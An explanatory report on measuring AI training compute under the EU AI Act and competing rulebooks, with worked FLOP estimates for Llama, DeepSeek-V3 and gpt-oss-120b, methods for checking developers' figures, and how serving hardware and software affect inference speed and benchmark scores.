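In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher that may have taken far more computation to train. Law firms' summaries differ on how the EU treats this. Technology's Legal Edge, a DLA Piper blog, states that the training compute of a distilled or quantised model must include the FLOP used to create the original. (Quantisation stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory.) Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, mentions new examples for synthetic data and merged models but does not mention a distilled model's teacher.

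The Commission's final text lets developers exclude "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". This exemption doesn't cover running the parent, so if the parent generates private data for the student model, the compute used to generate that data counts, including compute for discarded samples.

DLA Piper's account is right about quantised versions. They reuse the original's parameters, and the Commission counts the compute used to train any parameters a model takes over. The same rule would presumably apply to a student that starts with some of its teacher's parameters. The confusion may come from another passage, which mentions distillation while explaining a model's "lifecycle". The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. A small version distilled by the original developer could therefore keep the same legal status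 as the large one, but this would not require adding the teacher's FLOP to the student's.

Casper and colleagues consider an exemption for teacher models a serious loophole. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost left out its teacher, R1. If regulators accepted such accounting, developers would have a reason to move more of their computation into teacher models.

For a fixed teacher, Erben and colleagues count only the operations used to run it during distillation, because nobody can reliably measure how much of a student's ability comes from each FLOP spent on its teacher. If the teacher's training were counted in full, a teacher with ten students would have its training included in all ten totals, and adding them up would greatly overstate the computation that took place. But leaving out the teacher's training can make a single student look as if its abilities took almost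 no compute to produce, which is the more serious error if the purpose is to find capable models.

### Auxiliary models

Training can involve other models that guide or grade the main one. For example, a reward model scores the main model's answers, and a value function estimates how well an unfinished attempt is likely to turn out. The Commission excludes the compute used to train both. It makes no such exception for running them, so that compute probably counts under the general rule.

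Erben and colleagues use the 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as an example. One stage of its training used pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Several models wrote the answers, and another model graded them. A frozen copy of Tülu 3 then calculated its probability of writing each answer, and the training software used those probabilities as a reference while adjusting the working copy. The compute used to calculate the reference probabilities counts as training compute because they are useful only for this model, while the compute used to produce the prompts, answers and grades doesn't count because they could all help to train other models.

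The stage took about 8 operations per parameter per token, 6 for training and 2 for the frozen copy. With 150 million tokens and 405 billion parameters, that comes to about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Tülu's original model took around 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 80,000 times as much. Even so, the stage raised the model's average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Under the 20% limit, a developer could leave the stage's compute out of the total and barely change it, but this also means that even a precise FLOP count is a poor measure of what such a stage adds.

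The same study makes an exception for models that improve each other during training. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so the training of both counts. A value function that learns alongside the main model might also qualify, although the Commission's exemption covers value functions regardless.

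### Merged models

A developer can also build a model by averaging the parameters of several others or by using existing models as parts of a larger one. The Commission counts all the computation used to train the parameters that go into the result. Combining ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each would give a total of at least 10²⁶ FLOP.

Erben and colleagues object that ten models together are not ten times as capable as one, and that such a rule could discourage a useful technique. If the ten models become specialised parts of a larger model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for a total of 10²⁵. They acknowledge that a developer could then hide computation by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but had seen no evidence of this. When a developer averages the parameters of several models, they count any shared base once and add the training unique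 to each. This avoids double counting, but it is unclear why training compute should be summed for averaged models and not for specialised parts.

The Frontier Model Forum treats models as one if they have been trained together. If a developer combines several models and trains the result further, all the computation used to train them counts toward a single total. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter count as two models, each with its own total, even if they work together.

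### Experiments and abandoned branches

Developers usually run many smaller experiments before the main training run, and they may abandon some versions of the model. The AI Office's draft set the boundary mostly by timing, so research and test runs before the large pre-training run did not count. The Commission's final text instead excludes computation that improved the model only through what people learnt from it, such as research that led to a more efficient training method.

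The Frontier Model Forum excludes abandoned branches from training compute because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. Erben and colleagues compare these branches to earlier published research, which also helps later models without being counted in those models' totals. Casper and colleagues reply that developers repeatedly train, test and retrain until a model is good enough, or train several versions and pick the best, so the rejected versions are part of making the chosen one. They accept that it is unclear whether to count basic research, since a company may use the results in many models.

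Their argument is strongest when a developer picks the best of several full training runs. The Commission counts discarded synthetic samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones, and the same could be true of discarded runs. Its exemption for lessons learnt by people fits early experiments well, but does not clearly fit a run that was discarded because another performed better.

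### Recomputation and safety work

To save memory, training software can delete intermediate results and recalculate them when it works backwards through the model. Recalculating all of them adds roughly 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, an increase of about a third.

The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude recomputation, and the Forum explains that it saves memory without making the model more capable. Erben and colleagues in effect leave it out too, because they measure a chip's utilisation by the tokens it processes. Casper and colleagues object to the exclusion as part of a general case against loopholes, and would also count multiplications by zero if the hardware performs them. But it is hard to see what a developer could hide in recomputation, and counting it would give two identical models different totals if one developer had less memory. Someone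 who wants to know how long the chips were busy still needs to include it.

The rulebooks also differ on safety work. The Commission excludes tests that only diagnose a model, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It counts training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because that updates the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues would exempt both the tests and the refusal training, so that developers have no reason to cut back on them. They would also exempt filtering child abuse material out of training data. The developer would have to show an auditor that the work did not also improve the model's abilities.

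Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training. They argue that the line between safety and capability is often unclear and that some safety techniques make models more capable. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may present ordinary work as safety work, so they ask for a justification. At present, the choice will rarely change the total much. For example, if all of Llama 3's supervised fine-tuning took about 1% of its pre-training compute, the part devoted to refusals took less.

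### One model under four rulebooks

Suppose a developer pre-trains a language model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, recalculating intermediate results to save memory. It also runs experiments and abandons some training branches, using these only to learn what works. It generates private synthetic text, keeping one sample in ten, and distils the model from its own unreleased teacher, which supplies probabilities for each next token. It merges the model with a second branch and then applies reinforcement learning, using a separately trained reward model to grade the answers and keeping one in six. All the figures are invented, and compute is in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

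| Item | Spent | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Recomputation | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Experiments and abandoned branches | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Private synthetic data, with discarded samples | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Training the teacher | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
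| Running the teacher | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Training the second branch | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Writing answers in reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Learning from those answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training the reward model | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Running the reward model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
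| Safety testing | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22.9 | 10.6 | 8.6 | 7.0 | 22.6 |

The highest total is 3.2 times the lowest. The model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP under the Commission's rules and those of Casper and colleagues, but falls below it under the other two sets of rules. The Frontier Model Forum column is based on the assumption that anything without a rule does not count. If the Forum's members also counted the answers written during reinforcement learning, the total would be 8.0.

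Small changes can also move the model across the threshold. If the Commission counted only the synthetic samples that the developer kept, its total would fall from 10.6 to 8.8. Publishing the synthetic data would apparently reduce it to 8.6. The choice of teacher has the largest effect on Casper and colleagues' total, but even if the developer had used another company's free open model instead, that total would be 14.6, still above the threshold.

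Under the 20% limit, the developer could leave out nearly everything after the merger and report 6.9 instead of Erben and colleagues' total of 8.6. Reinforcement learning accounts for 1.5 of that total, and running the reward model and training for refusals add another 0.2, which together make up 19.8%. The regulator could ask for the missing items, but it would first have to suspect that they mattered.

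An itemised report of the kind Casper and colleagues recommend would avoid most of these problems. Readers can calculate all four totals from the "Spent" column and switch to another rule if the law changes, but they cannot work out the other totals from only one.

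## Calculating training compute and checking a reported figure

An itemised report must give the number of operations for each item, but chips don't display this number at the end of a run. Developers can use a profiler, software that records what a program does as it runs. However, *Please Report Your Compute* (Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu, 2023) found that profilers sometimes overcount or undercount operations. Most published figures therefore come from multiplying a few known quantities. The hardware method starts from the chips and how long they ran, and the architecture method starts from the size of the model and the amount of text.

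### The hardware method

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U is the utilisation. N × L × H is the most work the chips could have done in that time, and U is the fraction of it they actually did.

The European Commission applies the formula to an unnamed "Model H", a language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. GPU-hours already combine N and L, so the size of the cluster doesn't matter:

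- chip-seconds: 370,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.33 × 10⁹
- operations at peak speed: 1.33 × 10⁹ × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- operations at 50% utilisation: about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission gives as 6.5 × 10²³

If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the cluster used several types of chip, H is their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each.

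The 50% is an assumption and the weakest part of the estimate. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, which would put Model H's training compute between 2.6 × 10²³ and 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The peak speed also has to match the number format used in training, although the final count treats an operation in any format as one FLOP.

### The architecture method

The formula for training compute is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer can use it before training starts because it doesn't require information about chips.

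The 6 comes from the matrix multiplications that make up nearly all of the work. When a token passes forward through the model, the software multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations per parameter. On the backward pass, it does two calculations of about the same size. One finds how the error depends on each parameter, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the software can correct the previous layer. Each takes 2 operations per parameter, which brings the total to 6. Adjusting the parameters takes a few more operations, but only once per batch, which can contain millions of tokens.

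D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. The Commission's "Model G" was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. The parameters in the others aren't used for that token, so P has to be the number of active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

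The formula leaves out some small items, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. The largest omission is usually attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The compute for these comparisons grows with the length of the text but not with the number of parameters. For a standard design, attention adds a share of roughly n ÷ 12w, where n is the number of tokens the model processes together and w is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token.

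The Commission recommends 6PD for models whose parameter count P is much larger than n/12. Any language model would meet that condition, since n is at most a few million and P is usually in the billions. The wording looks like a slip, because w, not P, should be compared with n/12.

### Both methods applied to Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about its 405-billion-parameter model to use both methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 15.6 trillion training tokens, so the architecture method gives:

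6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. For the hardware method, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers the whole family, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B version. Each chip achieved 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s, or 38% to 43% of its peak, depending on the stage of training. At 400 trillion, the speed in the main configuration with 16,384 chips, the total is:

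30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 400 × 10¹² ≈ 4.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware figure is 17% higher, and two corrections account for most of the gap. The first is for attention, which 6PD omits. The model's width is 16,384, so attention adds about 4% when the model processes 8,192 tokens together and about 67% at 131,072. Meta used sequences longer than 8,192 for only about 800 billion tokens, 5% of the total, and lengthened them in steps. Including attention therefore raises 6PD by up to 7%, to about 4.07 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues calculated 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a more detailed formula. Leaving out attention would slightly exceed the Forum's 5% allowance.

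The other correction is for lost time. Training stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, mostly because of faulty hardware, and Meta reports that more than 90% of the time went to useful training. If the GPU-hours include the stoppages, and the stoppages took 10% of the time, the hardware figure falls to 4.0 × 10²⁵, within 2% of the corrected architecture figure.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because engineers usually calculate utilisation from the architecture. They multiply each chip's tokens per second by the operations per token, then divide by the chip's peak speed. When Meta trained an earlier model, LLaMA 65B, each A100 processed about 380 tokens per second. At 6 × 65 billion operations per token, that is 148 trillion FLOP/s, or 47.5% of the peak. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49.46%, probably because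 it also counts attention operations.

With utilisation calculated this way, the peak speed cancels out of the hardware formula, leaving 6P multiplied by the number of tokens. Both methods then use the same P, so comparing their results can't reveal an error in it. The hardware method adds the recorded number of hours, which a developer can check against bills and logs.

### How closely the methods agree

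Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare the geometric mean with the legal threshold. The geometric mean is the square root of the two estimates' product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean differs from each by a factor of about 1.18.

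Their annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, without explaining the change. The choice hardly matters for Llama 3.1 405B, since the geometric mean is 4.10 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is 4.09 × 10²⁵. The further apart the two estimates are, the more the harmonic mean is weighted toward the lower one.

The Commission lets developers choose any method, provided that they document their assumptions and uncertainties and that, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A developer that reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. An average disagreement of a factor of 1.4 exceeds this margin if the developer reports the lower estimate and the higher one is right. Reporting the geometric mean would keep both estimates within the margin if they differed by a factor of less than 1.69.

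Averaging the estimates makes sense when nobody knows which is better, but if the cause of the gap between them is known, as with Llama's lost time, it is better to correct for it.

The gap can also be much larger for small models. The table below divides 6PD by the operations the chips could have performed at peak speed in Meta's GPU-hours. The result is the utilisation needed for the two methods to agree. The Commission doesn't name Model H, but its size and GPU-hours match those of Llama 3.2 1B, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists with 9 trillion training tokens. The 8B and 70B models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

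| Model | H100-hours | 6PD, FLOP | Operations at peak speed, FLOP | Utilisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 370,000 | 5.4 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10²³ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 35% |

Small models may use a large cluster less fully, or their GPU-hours may include work that 6PD leaves out. In either case, assuming a standard utilisation of 50% is unsafe. If Model H is Llama 3.2 1B, the Commission's figure is 12 times the architecture estimate. The two estimates are on opposite sides of 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. The choice of average would matter here too, since the geometric mean of the two is 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP and the harmonic mean is almost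 exactly 10²³.

### Estimating models whose developers disclose little

Many developers publish neither a FLOP count nor the numbers needed to calculate one. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a large database of AI models, estimates the missing figures. Its paper *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out the same two methods, and researchers use whichever the available facts allow. When utilisation is unknown, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggest 30% for language models and 40% for others, though they are unsure of the best value. For Llama 3.1 405B, assuming 30% utilisation gives 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is slightly closer to Meta's total than the 4.4 × 10²⁵ calculated from the achieved speed, because the low default allows for lost time. If the number format is unknown, Epoch AI assumes the most likely one.

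GPT-4 shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training hardware, but Erben and colleagues cite a report of about 25,000 A100s, and they put a typical large training run at two to four months. At the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s:

- two months at 20% utilisation: about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- three months at 30% utilisation: about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- four months at 60% utilisation: about 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

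Even if the number of chips is right, the highest figure is six times the lowest, and the range includes the EU threshold. The range also includes the estimate of up to 3 × 10²⁵ that Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu published in 2023.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* also describes the confidence labels in the group's database. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 30. A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore covers a range from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Such estimates are still useful for tracking growth across many models and years, but they can't show whether one model is above a legal threshold.

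### Testing a developer's figure

The simplest test is whether the chips could have done that much computation. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 2.664 million H800-hours. At the chip's 16-bit peak, which is the same as the H100's, that allows at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵ at the 8-bit peak. The architecture figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ is well below both limits. The figure calculated from all 671 billion parameters, 6.0 × 10²⁵, is about three times the 8-bit limit.

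A regulator can also ask for both estimates and the numbers behind them. Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than a factor of 10 as evidence that a developer had broken the reporting rules. They think smaller gaps are harder to attribute to fraud, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2. The Llama 3.2 1B comparison suggests that even a gap of more than a factor of 10 can come from an honest mistake, such as a poor assumption about utilisation, so a gap that large is better treated as a reason to ask for logs.

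An auditor could also estimate the number of GPU-hours from electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 30.84 million GPU-hours would use up to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. The auditor would need the data centre's meter readings and would have to allow for cooling and other equipment. Records from a cloud provider could also be used to check the hours.

A model's performance gives a rougher estimate of its training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to predict text better and score higher on tests, so regulators could estimate compute from test scores and question developers whose models do unusually well for their reported totals. But a model can also do well because it learned from better data or from a stronger model's outputs, so a surprising score is a reason to investigate, not proof of false reporting.

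None of these calculations can detect a consistent set of invented numbers. If a developer halves both the reported tokens and the reported GPU-hours, the two methods will still agree, so independent records matter more than a second calculation from the same developer's figures.

### Common mistakes

| Mistake | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treating peak speed as achieved speed | Llama 3.1 405B's GPU-hours at full speed | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of about 4 × 10²⁵ |
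| Giving GPU-hours without the type of chip | One million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation | 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP on A100s, 1.4 × 10²⁴ on H100s |
| Using total instead of active parameters | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Confusing FLOP with FLOP/s | Taking the peak speed of 16,384 H100s, 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, for Llama's training total | More than two million times too low |
| Leaving long reinforcement learning out of 6PD | A model that writes trillions of tokens while it learns | Can miss a large part of the total |

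Dividing a total in FLOP by the cluster's achieved speed in FLOP/s should give a plausible training time, so this check catches many of these errors. For Llama, dividing 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that 16,384 chips achieved together gives about 67 days. The reported GPU-hours come to 78 days on the same number of chips.

A reported figure can also be for a different model. Notebookcheck credited Llama 3.1 405B with 39.3 million GPU-hours, which is Meta's total for the 8B, 70B and 405B models together. It also gave 16.55 trillion training tokens, which Meta had calculated for a hypothetical 402-billion-parameter model when it was choosing the size. The wrong GPU-hours give a hardware estimate of 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1.5 times the architecture estimate. Since the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, comparing them would not have exposed the error.

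Reinforcement learning compute has to be calculated separately because D normally covers only the text used in pre-training. If a model generates G tokens during reinforcement learning and is trained on K of them, the extra compute is about 2PG + 6PK. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size that generated 20 trillion tokens and was trained on 5 trillion of them, generation would take 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training on the 5 trillion would take 1.1 × 10²⁴. A figure based only on pre-training would therefore omit 44% of the total.

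The hardware method includes post-training if the developer reports the hours, but those hours need their own utilisation rate. EngGPT2's utilisation in post-training was less than half its pre-training rate, so applying the pre-training rate to the post-training hours would more than double the compute figure for post-training.

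## Describing what a system needs to run

A single FLOP count can describe how much computation training took, but describing what a model needs to run takes several measurements, because memory, speed, and the number of users served at once have different units and depend on different things. For example, "runs on one GPU" can mean that the model fits in one GPU's memory, that it answers one person at a comfortable speed, or that it serves a hundred people at once.

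| Quantity | Unit | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Memory to load the model | gigabytes (GB) | total parameters and numerical precision |
| Computation per token | FLOP per token | active parameters and length of the text |
| Speed for one user | tokens per second | how fast the chip reads its memory |
| Capacity for many users | tokens per second per chip, at a stated speed per user | chip, software and free memory |
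| Total for a task | FLOP or tokens per task | how much the model writes and how many attempts it makes |

OpenAI published enough about gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from August 2025, for readers to work out most of these. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token.

### Memory

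As with DeepSeek-V3, all of the model's parameters have to be in memory. Each of gpt-oss-120b's 36 layers contains 128 subnetworks, called experts, and uses four of them per token. The experts hold 114.7 billion of the parameters. OpenAI stores these in a format called MXFP4, which takes 4.25 bits per parameter. If the other 2.1 billion take 16 bits each, the model needs:

- experts: 114.71 × 10⁹ × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 60.9 GB
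- everything else: 2.12 × 10⁹ × 16 ÷ 8 ≈ 4.2 GB

The total of about 65 GB matches the 60.8 GiB file size in the model card (a GiB is about 1.07 GB) and fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. If every parameter were stored at 16 bits, the model would take 234 GB and nearly fill three such GPUs. The claim that the model runs on one GPU therefore depends on the number format.

The GPU also needs memory for the text. The software stores data about every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Half of gpt-oss-120b's layers use data from at most the last 128 tokens and need very little memory. Each of the other 18 stores 1,024 numbers per token, or 2,048 bytes at 16 bits per number, so all 18 need about 37 kilobytes per token. A conversation of the maximum length, 131,072 tokens, takes 4.8 GB. After loading the model, an 80 GB GPU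 has about 15 GB left, which is enough for three conversations of that length or around 40 of 9,000 tokens each.

### Computation per token

At about 2 operations per active parameter, gpt-oss-120b needs 2 × 5.13 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.03 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. This usual estimate leaves out attention, which adds about 295,000 operations for each earlier token across the 18 layers that attend to the whole text. Attention adds only 3% after 1,000 tokens, but it takes as much computation as the parameters after about 35,000 tokens and nearly four times as much at the maximum length. The estimate is therefore too low for long documents, especially for a model with so few active parameters.

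### Training hours and running hardware

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to its model card. One GPU would need 240 years to supply that, yet one GPU can run the finished model. The ratio of these figures is meaningless because the first is in GPU-hours and the second is a number of GPUs. A comparison requires knowing how many GPUs run the model and for how long. For example, a service running on 1,000 H100s would take 88 days to use as many GPU-hours as the training run.

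The training run took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 30% utilisation. That is enough compute to process roughly 220 trillion tokens with the finished model, leaving out attention. The 2.1 million hours may not include post-training, in which the model learned to reason. OpenAI gives that figure in its description of pre-training and gives no hours in its description of post-training.

### Speed and capacity

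To write one token for one user, a GPU has to read all the active parameters from its memory. For gpt-oss-120b, these take up about 5 GB. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) gives an H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which limits the chip to about 670 tokens per second for one user. Its peak arithmetic speed would allow 96,000, so peak FLOP/s is a poor predictor of how fast one person gets an answer.

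A GPU that serves several users can read a parameter once and apply it to tokens from several of them. Each user's answer arrives more slowly, but the total output rises. Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) measured this for gpt-oss-120b on a single GPU. With one request, the model wrote 190 tokens per second. With two, four and eight simultaneous requests, each user received 154, 120 and 95 tokens per second, so the total rose to about 760 with eight. Signal65 kept adding requests until the speed for each user fell below 20 tokens per second, and reached 64 requests on some GPUs and 128 on Nvidia's H200.

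A capacity figure needs a stated speed per user, because serving each user faster reduces total output. When SemiAnalysis raised the speed per user from 127 to 187 tokens per second, the output of AMD's MI355X fell from 19,134 tokens per second to 11,474. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* sets the speed per user at 50 tokens per second, with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. At that speed, Nvidia's B200 produces 44,489 tokens per second. AMD's older MI300X produces 8,067 with the same serving software and 4-bit precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI300X*. The MI300X tests ended in April 2026 and the newest B200 result is from June, so software updates may explain part of the gap.

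The figure also depends on which tokens it counts. Signal65's test with one request measured 190 tokens per second counting only output, but 2,764 counting input as well. SemiAnalysis appears to count both. If so, the B200 generates only about 4,900 output tokens per second, roughly a ninth of its total. That would be enough for about 100 users at 50 tokens per second each.

### The total for a task

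The computation for a task is roughly 2 × active parameters × tokens read and written per attempt × number of attempts, plus the computation for attention. A reasoning model can write very different amounts for the same question. gpt-oss-120b has low, medium and high reasoning levels, and its score without tools on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rises from 50.4% at the low level to 92.5% at the high level. OpenAI's text doesn't give this model's average response length, but the smaller gpt-oss-20b wrote more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem.

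At 190 tokens per second, gpt-oss-120b would take about one second and 2 × 10¹² FLOP to write a direct answer of 200 tokens. An answer of 20,000 tokens would take 105 seconds and about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, including attention. Some developers also sample many answers and choose the most common one. With 64 long answers, the total would be 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 8,000 times as much as for the short answer. The same GPU could produce either result, so "runs on one GPU" would be true of both.

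The total for a system that searches through possible steps should also include every branch it explored, even those it discarded, and the work of any other model that graded the branches.

### How the serving setup changes a score

The serving setup (the chips, numerical precision and software used to run a model) can change test scores as well as speed. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models through different API providers, companies that host models and charge for access. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, and averaged the scores from four runs. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and marked the answer wrong if they still failed.

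Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* that GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored from roughly 0% to 85% depending on the provider. Guessing would give about 25%, so most of the answers behind a score near 0% must have been missing or unusable. A slightly worse copy of the model couldn't score that low.

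Epoch AI's explanation is consistent with this. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits or allowed fewer output tokens than they advertised. Some returned empty or unfinished answers, including Mancer and AtlasCloud, which both scored below 40% in the chart The Decoder describes. In the tests of gpt-oss-120b, the service relaying requests to Amazon Bedrock did not pass on the correct reasoning level, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI normally reruns failed requests before it publishes a score, which would have narrowed the range.

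Ríos and colleagues write that much of the variation comes from hardware. The GLM-4.6 result is weak evidence for this, because the failures Epoch AI found were mostly in software and settings. Epoch AI mentions hardware as a possible cause, but says that splitting a model differently across GPUs has a small effect.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, compares providers of a model with a reference copy it runs itself, using three tests that cover calling software tools, answering hard academic questions and reasoning over long documents. In November 2026, the 15 providers of gpt-oss-120b scored between 78% and 104% of the reference, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The average time per task in the company's main set of benchmarks ranged from 0.9 to 86 minutes.

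The low scores again had causes other than the chip. On the tool test, some providers scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference, and Artificial Analysis points to differences in how they read and format tool calls. Some also produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same reasoning level, and the lowest-scoring providers produced about half as many tokens as the reference. A provider can look fast partly because its copy of the model generates fewer tokens.

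### Precision, software and hardware

Comparing providers can't isolate any one cause, because providers differ in several ways at once. Other studies changed one thing at a time.

Singh and colleagues describe a study of numerical precision in which Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Storing and processing numbers in an 8-bit floating-point format caused no measurable loss of accuracy. Using an 8-bit integer format reduced accuracy by 1% to 3%, and storing only the parameters as 4-bit integers often did about as well as the 8-bit integer format. Careful reductions in precision therefore seem unlikely to explain why a provider scores 78% of the reference, although a careless reduction might.

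The same paper describes software tests by Ratul and colleagues, who compared five programs for running models on one small Nvidia computer, the Jetson AGX Orin. An image classifier called ResNet-152 took 2.28 milliseconds per image with the fastest program and 285.5 with the slowest, 125 times as long. Its accuracy ranged from 72.0% to 76.6%. The hardware was the same throughout, so it can't explain either difference. The speed gap was much smaller for other models (1.9-fold for one), and the tests did not include language models.

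Three programs that serve language models on an H100 were also much closer in speed. With one request, the fastest generated 8% more tokens per second than the slowest, and with 100 requests it generated 16% more. The gap grew under heavy load in Singh and colleagues' figures, although they say it narrows.

Hardware can affect answers through rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of addition varies between chips, and between software on the same chip. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of its reasoning may then change too.

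Ríos and colleagues cite a study by Yuan and colleagues that found differences of up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in answer length, partly because of the inference hardware. They also cite work by Pape and colleagues showing that changing only the software can affect results on the same hardware. Hardware is therefore worth reporting even when it has little effect on accuracy. It affects speed much more, as the gap between the MI300X and the B200 shows.

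### MLPerf

The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf, a widely used set of benchmarks for AI hardware and software, with separate suites for training and inference. The training suite measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Submitters repeat the run several times, drop the fastest and slowest times, and average the rest. Everyone in the closed division uses the same model so that readers can compare systems. The open division allows other models.

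An MLPerf training time measures the computer, not the training compute behind a finished AI product. In the November 2026 round, Google reached the target for one model in 1.70 minutes with 8,192 of its TPUs, or about 232 chip-hours, compared with 2.1 million for gpt-oss-120b. Software also affects these results. AMD gained about 20% on unchanged hardware, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, so a result needs a software version as well as a chip name.

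The inference suite measures how fast a system runs a trained model while meeting limits on accuracy and delay. For Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons requires at least 99% of the accuracy of a 16-bit reference. In the test that imitates live users, 99% of requests must receive their first token within 6 seconds and later tokens within 175 milliseconds each. An offline test has no such time limits and measures only total output.

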